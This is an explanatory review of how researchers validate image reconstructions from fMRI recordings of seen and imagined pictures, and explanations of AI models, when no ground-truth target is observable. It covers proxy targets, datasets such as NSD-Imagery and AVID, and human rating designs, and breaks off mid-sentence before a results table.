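# Validating image reconstructions from brain recordings and explanations of AI models without ground truth

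## What is being validated and why the true answer is missing

Image reconstruction from brain activity turns a recording of a person's brain into a picture of what that person saw or imagined. Interpretability research similarly turns the numbers inside an artificial neural network into maps, images or sentences that people can inspect. Validating such a method means finding out whether its output matches what it should show. Often nobody can observe what it should show, so they can't compare the two.

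In *NSD-Imagery* (2025), Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues describe an experiment in which eight people memorised 18 letters, each standing for something to imagine. One letter stood for a photograph of a man riding a surfboard. Later, in a brain scanner, each participant saw only the letter inside an empty frame and had three seconds to imagine the photograph filling the frame. The participant then pressed a button for "vivid" or "not vivid". MIRAGE, a program that Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues introduced in *MIRAGE* (2026), produced a picture of a surfer from recordings of this kind.

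The researchers know which letter they showed and have the photograph that the participant memorised, but they can't see what the participant imagined. The imagined surfer may have faced the other way or had no wave under the board, or the image may have faded after a second. The participant's only report on it is a button press.

### One recording, step by step

The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures nerve cell activity indirectly. When part of the brain works harder, more blood flows into it, and the scanner detects the change in blood oxygen (Liu, Dong and colleagues, *A Survey on fMRI-based Brain Decoding for Reconstructing Multimodal Stimuli*, 2025). The technique is good at showing where something happens but poor at showing when. The blood also responds late, so Shen, Horikawa and colleagues shifted their recordings by four seconds in *Deep image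 reconstruction from human brain activity* (2019). At each time point, fMRI gives one value per voxel, a small block of tissue that measured 1.8 millimetres a side in the surfer experiment.

So the decoder receives the surfer as a list of numbers. The supplement to Kneeland's *NSD-Imagery* (2025) reports that most decoders use 13,000 to 16,000 voxels, all from the area at the back of the brain that responds most to pictures. The researchers rescale the values within each scanner run and average over repetitions of the same letter, because a single trial is very noisy. Each participant imagined each item 16 times. The "imagined surfer" in the data is therefore an average of several attempts, and if the attempts differed, it may not match any one of them.

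*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) divides a decoder into three components, which it calls the translator, the latent features and the generator. The translator converts this list of voxel values into latent features, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or a text. The generator converts the latent features into a picture. In symbols, a recording $x$ becomes a reconstruction $\hat I = G(h(x))$, where $h$ is the translator and $G$ is the generator. Many decoders use latent features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions, so that a photograph of a surfer and the words "a man on a surfboard" get similar lists.

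MIRAGE's translator is a ridge regression, one of the simplest tools available. To predict a feature it multiplies every voxel value by a weight and adds up the products. Training picks the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\|Xw + b - y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the voxel values from one trial, and $y$ holds the feature's true values for the pictures on those trials. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises large weights, which makes the translator less prone to fit noise. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second penalty. Kneeland and colleagues set it to 100,000 after trying values on the imagery recordings of four participants whom they left out of the main tests.

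The translator is trained only on trials in which people look at pictures. Nobody can compute the true $y$ for an imagined picture, and 18 items would also be far too few to train on. Applying the trained translator to imagery therefore assumes that the brain represents the same content in at least partly the same way whether a person sees it or imagines it. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) states this assumption and adds that it may not always hold. Brain activity is also weaker and spatially coarser during imagery than during viewing, so the translator receives less information than it did in training.

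The translator predicts four sets of features from the surfer recording. The first, 91,168 numbers, goes to an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores pictures, which turns the numbers into a rough layout of 64 by 64 pixels. The second, 768 image features from CLIP, summarises what the picture contains. The third, a set of text features, serves as a caption. The generator, a diffusion model called Stable Cascade, starts from a noisy version of the layout and removes the noise step by step, guided by the image and text features. It produces 16 candidates this way, and the program keeps the one whose CLIP features are closest to the fourth predicted set. This choice uses only the recording, not the memorised photograph.

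A diffusion model learns what pictures look like from a vast number of them, and it will turn almost any features into a realistic picture. A generator's prior is what it tends to produce regardless of its input. The prior supplies much of the detail that makes a reconstruction look like a photograph, so in a reconstructed image of a surfer, the spray behind the board or the cut of the wetsuit may not have come from the brain.

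### The datasets and decoders that recur

Most current decoders are trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs (Allen, 2022, *A massive 7T fMRI dataset*). NSD-Imagery is an extra session with the same eight people. Its 18 items are six bars and crosses, six complex pictures (five photographs and one artwork) and six single words such as "banana" and "stripes".

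Deeprecon, the dataset of Shen and colleagues, is older and smaller. Three people looked at 1,200 training photographs and then at test images. The test images were photographs from other categories, coloured shapes and letters. In a separate experiment, the same people imagined 25 of the test images when prompted by words. According to Shirakawa and colleagues, the dataset's designers deliberately avoided overlap between training and test images, which makes it useful for testing whether a decoder can handle images unlike those it was trained on.

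Shen's group also built iCNN, the oldest of the six decoders discussed below. Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto's method and Brain Diffuser, by Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen, both use text features to guide a diffusion model. Scotti, Banerjee and colleagues presented MindEye1 in *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023) as a way to both reconstruct a viewed image and pick it out from similar candidates. Its successor, MindEye2, can adapt to a new person with about an hour of recordings. Of the six, only MIRAGE was built mainly to reconstruct imagined pictures.

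| Decoder | Translator | Latent features | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCNN | Linear, one small model per feature | Responses at all layers of an object-recognition network | Adjusts pixels until the picture's own features match the predicted ones |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | Linear | Autoencoder features, CLIP text features | Stable Diffusion |
| Brain Diffuser | Linear (ridge regression) | Autoencoder features, CLIP image and text features | Versatile Diffusion |
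| MindEye1 | Multilayer neural network | CLIP image features | Versatile Diffusion |
| MindEye2 | Multilayer neural network | A larger set of CLIP image features | SDXL unCLIP, also a diffusion model |
| MIRAGE | Linear (ridge regression) | Autoencoder features, a compact set of CLIP image features, CLIP text features | Stable Cascade |

### When a target exists

How much of the true answer is missing depends on what the person in the scanner is doing. If the person is looking at a photograph, researchers can compare the reconstruction with that photograph. But they still know only the stimulus, which may differ from what the person experiences. Kamitani and colleagues call perfectly accurate perception an idealisation. In some visual illusions, for example, the viewer sees a line that is not on the screen, so a reconstruction that included the line would match the experience but not the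 stimulus. For ordinary photographs, researchers ignore this difference and use the photograph as the target.

When participants imagine a cued picture, such as the surfer, the memorised photograph serves as a proxy target, an observable stand-in for the picture in the participant's head. Experimenters try to keep the two close. Shen's participants could view the word-picture pairs during every break between runs, and after each trial they rated how vivid their image was, on a scale that included an option for failing to recognise the target. These precautions make it more likely that a participant had the right picture in mind, but experimenters still cannot see that picture, and Kneeland and colleagues concede that it may differ from the cued one in ways that are hard to predict. This difference, known as the proxy gap, affects every comparison with the memorised photograph.

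Some mental content has no image to compare a reconstruction with, even in principle. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, class dreams among the states that lack even a stand-in for that image. No experimenter assigns the content of an involuntary dream, and the only record of it is what the sleeper can report after waking. The single words in NSD-Imagery pose a milder form of the same problem. A participant who got the letter for "mammal" could imagine any mammal, and MIRAGE returned a cat. A rater can confirm that a cat is a mammal but can't check whether the participant imagined a cat, because there is no record of which mammal they imagined.

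Zhang and colleagues distinguish such open concepts from cues that experimenters could build by rule. For example, an instruction to imagine a red cross to the left of a blue circle describes a picture that the participant has never seen but a computer can draw. That drawing would be a proxy target, like the surfer photograph. The word "mammal" doesn't specify an animal or a viewpoint, so it gives the computer no particular picture to draw.

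### Explanations of AI models

Researchers face a similar problem when they try to explain what an artificial neural network does. In this field, an explanation is any account of why a model gave an output or what some part of it represents.

An attribution map is an explanation of a single output. For a classifier that labels a photograph "surfer", it colours each pixel by how much that pixel contributed to the label. One simple way to compute the map is to calculate how much the "surfer" score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

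Other methods explain part of the network, such as a single unit, by showing images that activate it strongly. Researchers either search a large collection for such images or make one by starting from noise and changing the pixels until the unit responds strongly. iCNN's generator works similarly to make an image, but it changes the pixels until a whole set of features matches those predicted from brain activity.

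To write a text description, a language model reads passages that strongly activate an internal feature of another model and states what they have in common, such as "references to surfing". Some newer methods train a language model to turn a pattern of internal activity directly into a sentence. Researchers also draw circuits, which are diagrams showing which internal parts of a model pass information to which others to produce an output.

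A neural network is much easier to examine than a brain. Researchers can read every number inside it, run the same input twice with the same result, and change one internal value to see what follows. But the numbers come without labels, and no document lists the correct description of a unit or the true reason for an output. Researchers can't directly observe the state they want from a brain scan, whereas with a model they can observe the state but lack a correct account of it in terms that people understand.

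Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Suppose a classifier has learned to answer "surfer" whenever it receives breaking waves, because nearly all the surfers in its training photographs were riding one. It gives the label to an empty sea and misses a man carrying his board across a car park. Most people would find an attribution map convincing if it highlighted a surfer and his board, even though the classifier had relied on the waves. If the map correctly highlighted the foam, many viewers would conclude that the mapping method had failed. People judge an explanation by how they would have done the task themselves, and the model may have done it differently.

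### A hidden target and a fluent output

For both the imagined surfer and the surfer classifier, we can't see what the output should match. This problem is worse because many of these methods end in a system with a strong prior, which produces a polished result whether or not its input was useful. Diffusion models produce photorealistic images even from poor features, and Shirakawa and colleagues obtained convincing pictures from random brain data. A language model asked what twenty unrelated passages have in common will usually still write a tidy sentence.

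Surfers are a particularly awkward test because NSD contains many of them. Kneeland and colleagues warn that the training photographs heavily influence what MIRAGE produces, and they name surfers as a subject it handles better than rarer ones, such as birds. A reconstructed surfer could mean that the recording carried a good deal of information about the imagined scene: a person, upright, on water, leaning to one side. It could also mean that the recording carried only a faint hint of "outdoors, sport" and that the translator and generator filled in the most common matching picture. Both processes can produce the same sharp photograph, so nobody can tell which one occurred by looking at it.

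## Choosing what to compare the output with

Researchers can't compare MIRAGE's image of a surfer with the picture in the participant's head, so they have to score it against a proxy. This can be a picture the participant saw seconds earlier, a picture memorised before the session, a word or spoken description, or whatever the participant draws, picks out or says afterwards. Each proxy differs from the imagined picture in its own way, and each lets something other than imagery affect the score.

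### Where the imagined picture comes from

Zhang and colleagues sort imagery experiments into three levels by the kind of memory they rely on. In maintenance, the participant sees a picture during the trial and holds it in mind after it disappears. In recall, the participant memorised the picture before the session and remembers it when cued, as in the surfer example. In generation, the participant makes up a picture from a word, category or description.

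Maintenance gives the closest proxy because the picture was on the screen moments earlier, but the recording may still contain traces of seeing it. The largest public imagery dataset for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, shows the target picture for four seconds before each four-second imagery period. A decoder whose output matches the picture could be using signals from the end of the viewing, the memory of the picture or an imagined picture, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

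People can also hold a picture in memory with little or no mental imagery. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, researchers asked people with strong and weak imagery to remember images over a short delay, then reconstructed the images from early visual cortex, where the cortex first processes input from the eyes. The reconstructions were equally accurate in both groups. A good score in this kind of memory experiment is therefore evidence that the person remembered the picture, but it doesn't show whether they saw anything in their mind's eye.

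Recall avoids the leftover viewing signal by putting time between seeing and imagining. In the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed, every imagery reconstruction scored against an image came from recall. But memories fade and drift, so the proxy gap is probably wider than in maintenance. A generator with a strong prior can also match a memorised photograph easily. If the photograph shows a surfer, for example, a typical picture of a surfer may look a lot like it.

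Generation is harder to fake in this way because there is no stored picture to reproduce, but it is also harder to score. Participants may also recall a picture instead of generating one. Zhang and colleagues point to a 2017 experiment that cued participants with category names and let them choose what to picture. The participants had already seen example pictures from each category, so some may have remembered one.

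### NSD-Imagery: a memorised picture

NSD-Imagery is the main test of recall. Its 18 items are split into simple, complex and conceptual sets, the last consisting of single words. The simple set has four black bars, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and two crosses, + and ×, all on a grey background. For the complex set, Kneeland and colleagues chose five NSD photographs to cover a range of familiarity, based on how well participants had recognised them in the original sessions. The sixth picture is Kehinde Wiley's artwork *The Two Sisters*.

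Each participant completed 12 runs, and each run repeated the six items of one set eight times, which makes 576 trials. Every trial lasted four seconds, with three seconds for the task and one for rest. The runs had three different tasks:

- **Viewing (three runs).** The picture appeared with a letter at its centre, and the participant pressed a button to say whether the two matched.
- **Imagery (six runs).** The participant saw only the letter, imagined the item and rated its vividness, as in the surfer trial.
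- **Attention (three runs).** The participant watched a rapid series of pictures for the cued item. Kneeland and colleagues recommend leaving these runs out when testing decoders.

Researchers can compare the imagery scores with scores from the viewing runs, which use the same participants and pictures but have a known target. If a decoder fails to reconstruct a picture of a surfer while the participant is looking at it, researchers can learn little about imagery from its failure on the imagined surfer.

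This comparison isn't possible for the concept words. When "mammal" came up in a viewing run, the researchers showed a different photograph of a mammal on each trial, so an average over those trials mixes the responses to different photographs. In the imagery runs, the participant chose which mammal to imagine. If the researchers had used one of the photographs as the target, a decoder that correctly recovered an imagined cow would have scored lower because the photograph showed an elephant. They instead asked human raters to compare these reconstructions with the word.

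### AVID: a spoken description

A sentence specifies more than a word does, and the participant can follow it without having seen the picture. In *AVID*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded nine Mandarin speakers in the scanner as they listened, eyes closed, to descriptions such as "A bus is driving on the road." Each 12-second trial began with an eight-second imagery window, which included the four-to-six-second description and the participant's rating of the image's vividness on a four-point scale. A beep ended the window, and four seconds of rest followed. The experimenters asked participants to imagine a still scene containing only what the sentence mentioned and not to recall a personal experience.

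The dataset has 20,000 trials, totaling about 67 hours of recording. Its complex part uses 800 sentences that began as photo captions. Its simple part, which seven of the nine people completed, uses 400 short descriptions such as "On the left, there is a blue diamond."

The photograph behind each caption, which the researchers call the source image, is a poor proxy for what the participant imagined, because the caption leaves out most of what the photograph shows and the participant imagines the rest. So Shen, Li and colleagues score each reconstruction against both the source image and the description, and treat agreement with the description as the main measure. For most of these scores they use pairwise identification, the share of comparisons in which a reconstruction is closer to its own target than to another target, with 50% expected from guessing.

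| Decoder | Complex: source image | Complex: description | Simple: source image | Simple: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 59.6% | 66.8% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| MindEye1 | 65.9% | 67.8% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| MindEye2 | 57.8% | 58.0% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| MindBridge | 65.8% | 67.7% | 55.7% | 55.7% |

(These figures use CLIP features. MindBridge is a decoder that trains on several people at once. The others had different training data, so the rows don't amount to a ranking of designs.)

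Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder scores noticeably better when its output is compared with the description than with the photograph, as one would expect if it recovered some of the content but not the composition. MindEye2's two scores are nearly the same. One score comes from comparing two pictures and the other from comparing a picture with text, so small differences between them mean little.

The AVID decoders are trained on imagery recordings with the source images as targets, so the difference between a source image and what the person imagined affects what the decoders learn as well as how they score. In NSD-Imagery, the decoders are trained on viewed pictures, and the source image stands in for the imagined one only during testing.

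A spoken cue also brings back the maintenance problem in another form. The participant hears the sentence during the imagery window, so the recording contains responses to speech and meaning along with any imagery, and a decoder could match the description by decoding the sentence. To check this, the researchers used separate scans, in which people listened to speech and other sounds without imagining anything, to locate the regions that respond to speech and language. They then trained MindEye1 separately on the speech regions, the language regions and the remaining cortex. The remaining cortex gave significantly better reconstructions than either of the others on seven of ten measures, so the decoder is unlikely to have relied on hearing the sentence alone. But the remaining cortex isn't purely visual, and it may still represent the sentence's meaning without any mental picture.

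### How far the proxy can mislead

For one kind of score, Zhang and colleagues give an exact limit on how wrong the score can be if the imagined picture differs from the proxy.

Write $\hat I$ for the reconstruction, $I_c$ for the cued picture and $s$ for the imagined one. Suppose the score is a distance $d$, so that lower is better. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going straight from one point to another is never longer than going via a third. Applying it twice gives

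$$d(\hat I, s) \le d(\hat I, I_c) + d(I_c, s),$$

$$d(\hat I, I_c) \le d(\hat I, s) + d(I_c, s).$$

In the first line, move $d(\hat I, I_c)$ to the left. In the second, move $d(\hat I, s)$ to the left. Together they say that the measured distance and the true distance can't differ by more than the proxy gap, $\Delta = d(I_c, s)$:

$$|d(\hat I, I_c) - d(\hat I, s)| \le \Delta.$$

Suppose a reconstruction is 0.30 from the cued picture and the proxy gap is 0.20. The true distance then lies between 0.10 and 0.50. A second reconstruction at 0.45 looks worse, but its true distance lies between 0.25 and 0.65, so it could be the closer of the two.

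Comparing with the memorised photograph instead of the imagined picture can reverse the ranking of two decoders. In a simple case, only the surfer's horizontal position varies. He stands in the centre of the photograph, but the participant imagined him 0.20 to the right. Decoder A puts him 0.30 to the left of centre and decoder B puts him 0.45 to the right. A is closer to the photograph (0.30 against 0.45), but B is closer to the imagined picture (0.25 against 0.50). The ranking is certain to be the same for both only if the decoders' distances from the photograph differ by more than twice the gap between the photograph and the imagined picture, which means by more than 0.40 here.

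The 0.20 is invented. Nobody can measure the gap on a real trial, because that would require the imagined picture, but researchers can choose experiments that probably keep it small. Zhang and colleagues expect the gap to be smallest for maintenance, larger for recall and largest when a participant makes up a picture from a word.

Most scores in this field, including similarity scores, identification tests and human ratings, aren't distances. They don't have to obey the triangle inequality, so the limit doesn't hold for them in general. Suppose the participant's image faded until only the wave was left, and the decoder returned a surfer standing on a beach. A rater might find the reconstruction similar to the photograph because both show a surfer, and the imagined wave similar to the photograph because both show the same sea. Yet the reconstruction and the imagined wave have hardly anything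 in common. In an identification test, a small change in the target can also turn a right answer into a wrong one if two options were almost equally close.

For these scores, Zhang and colleagues define proxy bias as the score against the proxy minus the score the same reconstruction would get against the imagined picture. More trials don't remove this bias, because averaging only reduces errors that fall randomly on both sides of the true value, such as scanner noise. If a participant always imagines the surfer facing the wrong way, all 16 repetitions contain the same error, and so does their average. The bias also depends on the person, the cue and the reconstruction, so it can favour one decoder over another or make two experiments impossible to compare.

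Some of these errors are probably common to most people. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* (Dijkstra, 2024) describes a study in which researchers asked people to imagine someone walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table, then asked them about details such as the colour of the ball and the person's clothes. Most participants had not imagined most of these details. If people imagine surfers in the same way, many don't picture a particular wetsuit, and a decoder that leaves out the wetsuit's details will get a lower score in a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the photograph, even though the participant left them out too.

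### When people see something other than the stimulus

Researchers can test whether reconstructions follow experience by making a person's experience differ from the stimulus in a known way. This test suits the aim Kamitani and colleagues set for the field of reproducing what a person experiences, not merely what is on the screen.

One way is to keep the screen the same and change what people attend to. In *Attention modulates neural representation to render reconstructions according to subjective appearance* (Horikawa and Kamitani, 2022), seven people viewed two photographs overlaid at equal contrast and attended to one while ignoring the other. The decoder had been trained only on single photographs. Raters then chose which of the two photographs each reconstruction resembled more. They picked the attended one slightly more often than not (95% confidence interval 57.1% to 59.3%, averaged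 over participants). Participants attended to each photograph in half of its pair's trials, so one photograph standing out more couldn't produce this result. One participant's reconstructions showed no significant effect.

To measure how attention changed what people saw, the researchers also ran a separate experiment in which five people adjusted the contrast of the two photographs to match how the overlay had looked while they attended to one of them. On average, they gave the attended photograph 55.6% of the contrast. The features decoded from the brain recordings best matched an overlay in which it had 56.4%. Each photograph had 50% of the contrast on the screen, so the decoder's output was closer to the reported appearance than to the physical stimulus. The match is only an average, though. The best-fitting contrast varied between the layers of the network that supplied the features,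 and Horikawa and Kamitani call the match a rough approximation.

In an illusion, people see something that isn't on the screen. Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023) used two kinds in *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*. In one, two sets of parallel lines are shifted against each other, and a line appears where they meet. In the other, neon colour spreading, colour seems to leak out of a few coloured segments and fill a whole disc or rectangle. For each illusion they drew a version with a real line or a real patch of colour in the same place, so they could compare the reconstructions with a picture of the experience as well as with the stimulus. They also drew control versions that weakened or removed the illusion. Before scanning, they asked the seven participants what they saw in each picture, without saying which ones were illusions, and confirmed that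 the illusions worked.

When the illusory line was at right angles to the printed ones, 61.1% of reconstructions had a main direction closer to the illusory line. Cheng and colleagues then gave the generator the features of the stimulus itself instead of those decoded from the brain, with noise added to match the decoded features. The figure fell almost to zero, so the generator wasn't producing the line on its own. The effect also weakened when they reduced the printed lines to three, which weakens the illusion for people too. The colour results were less consistent. Reconstructions showed more colour than in the control version for all seven participants with the illusory disc, but for only three of six with the rectangle.

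These are the best examples of reconstructions that match what people experienced rather than the stimulus. They work because researchers could find out independently what the participants saw, and the participants were looking at a picture that produced much the same experience in everyone. When someone imagines a surfer, researchers have no such picture and no independent way to find out what the person sees, and the signal is weaker.

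### Vividness and people without imagery

A vividness rating is the easiest report to collect on an imagined picture, but it can't serve as a target because someone who vividly imagines the wrong picture will still rate it as vivid. It can be used to show how scores change with the strength of the imagery. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting this, and note that none of the studies behind their table of imagery scores does so, even though NSD-Imagery includes a vividness rating for each trial.

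AVID shows how rough such ratings can be. Several participants pressed the same button on most trials, so the researchers compared each person's 100 most vivid and 100 least vivid stimuli. The most vivid stimuli produced more repeatable responses in some brain regions, but only one of the eight comparisons remained significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. That result was for the postcentral gyrus, in the complex part of the dataset. The region mainly handles touch, so pressing the rating buttons could partly explain the result. All of AVID's participants had also reported fairly vivid imagery before they were accepted, so the dataset leaves out the people for whom the question is hardest.

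People with aphantasia have little or no voluntary imagery. Researchers usually identify them by low scores on the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire. According to *Missing images*, their pupils also contract less than usual when they try to imagine a scene, so self-report isn't the only sign.

*Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics* (Horikawa, 2025) tests decoding in people who report little or no visual imagery. Horikawa trained decoders on brain activity from viewing objects and applied them to activity from trying to imagine objects. The decoders identified the categories people were trying to imagine above chance, and nearly as well as in people with typical imagery. If reconstructions depended on the experience of an image, decoding should have failed in people with aphantasia. Horikawa concludes that researchers should be cautious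 about treating decodable content as evidence of conscious experience.

Zhang and colleagues cite a complicating result from Chang and colleagues, who studied V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The content of attempted imagery was also decodable there in people with aphantasia, but a classifier trained on brain activity from viewing didn't transfer to their imagery. Its accuracy was 26.2%, indistinguishable from chance, compared with 43.9% in people with typical imagery. Horikawa's decoders did transfer, perhaps because they used more of the visual cortex and only had to identify the right category.

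A decoder could in principle reconstruct the correct surfer from the brain activity of someone who experienced no mental picture. The reconstruction would score very well against the memorised photograph, even though the photograph was standing in for a mental picture that never existed. A match with the photograph supports the claim that the brain activity carried information about the surfer. To claim that the person saw him in the mind's eye, researchers also need the person's report.

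### Better targets

Zhang and colleagues propose three ways to score pictures that participants make up. One is to ask participants afterwards what they imagined. Someone given "mammal" could draw the animal, describe it or pick it out from a set of pictures, which would at least show whether it was a cat. But a drawing depends on skill, a set of pictures may suggest details that the participant didn't imagine, and any later report relies on memory of something that lasted three seconds.

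Another option is to have each participant repeat the word and check for consistency within a person. If one participant tends to imagine a cat and another a cow, a reconstruction of the first person's "mammal" should resemble that person's other attempts more than the second person's. This test needs no target picture and has a known chance level, but it assumes that people imagine roughly the same thing each time. Researchers also train most decoders separately on each person, so one person's reconstructions may look alike whatever the content. They would need to check that a "mammal" reconstruction resembles the same person's other "mammal" reconstructions more than their reconstructions of a different word, such as "banana".

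The third is compositional cueing, in which the cue describes a new combination of familiar parts, like the red cross to the left of a blue circle. It rules out recall of a stored picture and allows wrong answers that are hard to distinguish from the right one. A blue cross to the left of a red circle has the same shapes and colours, so a decoder that recovers only a list of parts can't tell the two pictures apart. The picture a computer draws from the cue is still only a proxy, because the cue doesn't specify the size of the circle or the shade of red.

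None of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed scored imagery reconstructions in this way. The simple part of AVID, which came out after their search closed, comes close. The researchers built 351 of its 400 descriptions by rule from letters, digits, shapes, colours and positions, though each describes a single item rather than an arrangement of several. They then used an AI model that can answer questions about pictures to label the colour, position and identity of the item in each reconstruction. The model was reliable on the original drawings, making no mistakes about colour or position and few about identity.

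In the reconstructions, the best decoder for colour was right 35.6% of the time, compared with 25.8% for guessing. The best for position was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 20%, and the best for identity 3.4%, compared with about 1%. The participants had heard exactly what to imagine, so differences between the imagined item and the drawing are unlikely to explain most of these errors. A simple classifier that predicted position from the recordings without producing an image was right 44% of the time, which suggests that the decoders lost some of the information when producing the image.

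## Collecting human judgements of reconstructed images

Once researchers have chosen a target, such as the memorised photograph of the surfer, they need to judge how well a reconstruction matches it. Automatic scores are quick, but they can miss a resemblance that a person would spot at once. This happened when Shen and colleagues reconstructed coloured shapes that their three participants had imagined. They correlated each reconstruction's pixels with those of the right shape and a wrong one. The right shape had the higher correlation 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Thirteen human raters picked the right shape 83.2% of the time. For shapes that the participants had seen, the figures were 70.5% for pixel correlation and 91.0% for the raters.

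These figures leave out the imagined photographs. Shen's group reconstructed those too, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the reconstructions were poor and that the group published only examples, without scores.

Kneeland and colleagues treat human ratings, rather than automatic scores, as the definitive standard for MIRAGE. But the meaning of a rating depends on the question raters answer and the images they see side by side.

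### Picking the matching image

The most common design is the two-alternative forced choice. In Kneeland's version, a rater sees the photograph of the surfer and two reconstructions. One comes from recordings of a participant imagining the surfer, and the other, the distractor, from recordings of the same participant imagining something else, such as a plate of doughnuts. The rater clicks the one that looks more like the photograph. Raters have to choose even if they see no resemblance, so guessing is right 50% of the time on average.

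The choice of distractor largely determines how hard the task is. Kneeland and colleagues always took it from the same decoder, participant, stimulus set (simple, complex or conceptual) and condition (viewing or imagery). If the distractor had come from another decoder, raters could have picked the sharper image. If it had been a reconstruction of a black cross, they could have picked whichever image looked more like a photograph, without looking for a surfer.

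Researchers can also show raters one reconstruction with two possible targets, as Horikawa and Kamitani did in their attention experiment. Suppose a broken decoder returns the same image of a surfer for every recording. Raters choosing between two of its reconstructions see identical images and have to guess. If they instead choose between two photographs, they always pick the surfer when he is an option, so they are right whenever he is the target and wrong whenever he is the distractor. Accuracy averages 50% in both layouts over a balanced set of trials, but in the second layout it is 100% for the surfer photograph alone. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for every picture, because results for a few favourites can mislead.

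The wording of the question also matters, because "more similar" leaves each rater to decide whether colour, layout or subject counts most. Shen and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 83.2%, which does not show the difference between shape and colour. When raters judged the two separately, accuracy averaged over the three participants was 87.0% for shape but only 64.8% for colour, and colour accuracy for one participant was 56.7%.

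A forced choice can't measure how good a reconstruction is, because when the alternative is a doughnut, people choose a blurry upright figure on a blue background as easily as they would choose a perfect copy of the photograph.

### Scoring similarity and comparing decoders

Researchers can measure degrees of resemblance by asking raters for a score on a continuous scale. Kneeland's raters saw a target picture with two reconstructions of it, one from a viewing trial and one from an imagery trial. They dragged each reconstruction onto a plot, where vertical position showed how similar they thought it was to the target and horizontal position showed how confident they were.

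These scores depend heavily on which other images are on the screen. The same reconstruction of a surfer may score well next to a grey smear but badly next to a better reconstruction. Kneeland and colleagues therefore used the scores mainly to compare images that appeared together, and they warn against using them to rank decoders.

Kneeland and colleagues asked whether the pictures that a decoder reconstructs well when people view them are also the ones it reconstructs well when people imagine them. The correlations between the viewing and imagery scores were positive but weak, from 0.13 for MindEye2 to 0.22 for iCNN. Even at 0.22, the viewing score accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the imagery score. Correlations this small give only weak support to their inference that better decoders of seen pictures will probably also be better at imagined ones, by an amount that depends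 on the decoder's design.

A head-to-head comparison tests which of two decoders does better on the same recording. In *MindEye2* (2024), Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues trained MindEye2 and Brain Diffuser on one hour of recordings per participant, then showed raters a photograph the participant had seen and a reconstruction from each decoder. Raters chose MindEye2's reconstruction 53.01% of the time. This result is only relative, since one decoder can win clearly even when both are bad.

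In such a comparison, raters can prefer a decoder's images for their content or for their realism. Zhang and colleagues warn that raters reward images that look natural, and raters did prefer MindEye2's images after a final step that makes them more realistic. But when Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues looked at trials where raters had chosen Brain Diffuser's image, they often found that both reconstructions were poor. MindEye2's was a realistic picture of the wrong thing, while Brain Diffuser's was distorted but had a few correct features. They suggest that raters may prefer the distorted image in such cases. This explanation is a guess based on looking through examples, and they did not test it separately.

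### Rating against a word

For the single words in NSD-Imagery, raters see the word instead of a target picture. In the forced choice, a rater might read "banana" and choose between a reconstruction from the banana trials and one from another word's trials.

Kneeland and colleagues also compared decoders head to head. Raters read the word and placed reconstructions by two randomly chosen decoders on the similarity plot. For each pair of decoders, the researchers averaged the difference between the two scores across all the pair's trials. On average, MIRAGE scored higher than every other decoder.

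Three of the six words in the forced-choice task, "mammal", "zebra" and "stripes", all fit a good picture of a zebra. A rater who reads "mammal" and sees a cat and a zebra cannot tell which image belongs to the word, even if both reconstructions are perfect. Raters identified MIRAGE's reconstructions of the words 77.68% of the time, and this overlap may explain some of the errors.

### Choosing outputs and recruiting raters

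A diffusion model can produce many different images from one recording. Kneeland and colleagues generated ten per recording with each decoder and drew the images for the ratings from all ten. Using only the image closest to the memorised photograph would have raised accuracy without improving the decoding, because the selection would have depended on the photograph itself. MIRAGE selects from 16 candidates using only the recording, so its selection doesn't have this flaw.

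The main illustrations in NSD-Imagery and MIRAGE show each decoder's best-scoring outputs, while the median and worst ones are in the supplements. Anyone who judges the decoders by the main illustrations is looking at better images than the raters typically saw.

Kneeland and colleagues recruited 500 raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each rater was paid $1.50 for 36 trials, which took a median of 6 minutes and 17 seconds. Raters didn't know which condition an image came from. The researchers kept the sessions short so that people's standards wouldn't drift, and used many raters so that no one person's habits would affect the results much.

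Each rater also got six attention checks, in which one of the options was the target picture itself. The researchers excluded the five people who failed at least two of these. This catches most people who click at random, but if all six checks were two-way choices, about 11% of them would still pass, because 7 of the 64 possible patterns of answers contain at most one mistake. Random clicking pulls accuracy towards 50%, so those who pass make a decoder look slightly worse than it is.

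*MindEye2* had far fewer raters, 58, also recruited through Prolific. Its three comparisons had 1,200 trials each, spread evenly over four NSD participants.

### What raters found

*MindEye2* reports the highest accuracy. Raters saw a photograph from NSD's test set of 1,000 images, MindEye2's reconstruction of it and a random reconstruction from the same test set, and picked the correct reconstruction 97.82% of the time. According to Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues, only two earlier papers had included such a test. Takagi and Nishimoto's original method reached 84.29%, and a version of MindEye1 with an added optimisation step reached 95.62%.

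Raters identified the right reconstruction less often with NSD-Imagery, even for pictures that the participants were looking at. The table shows the percentages.

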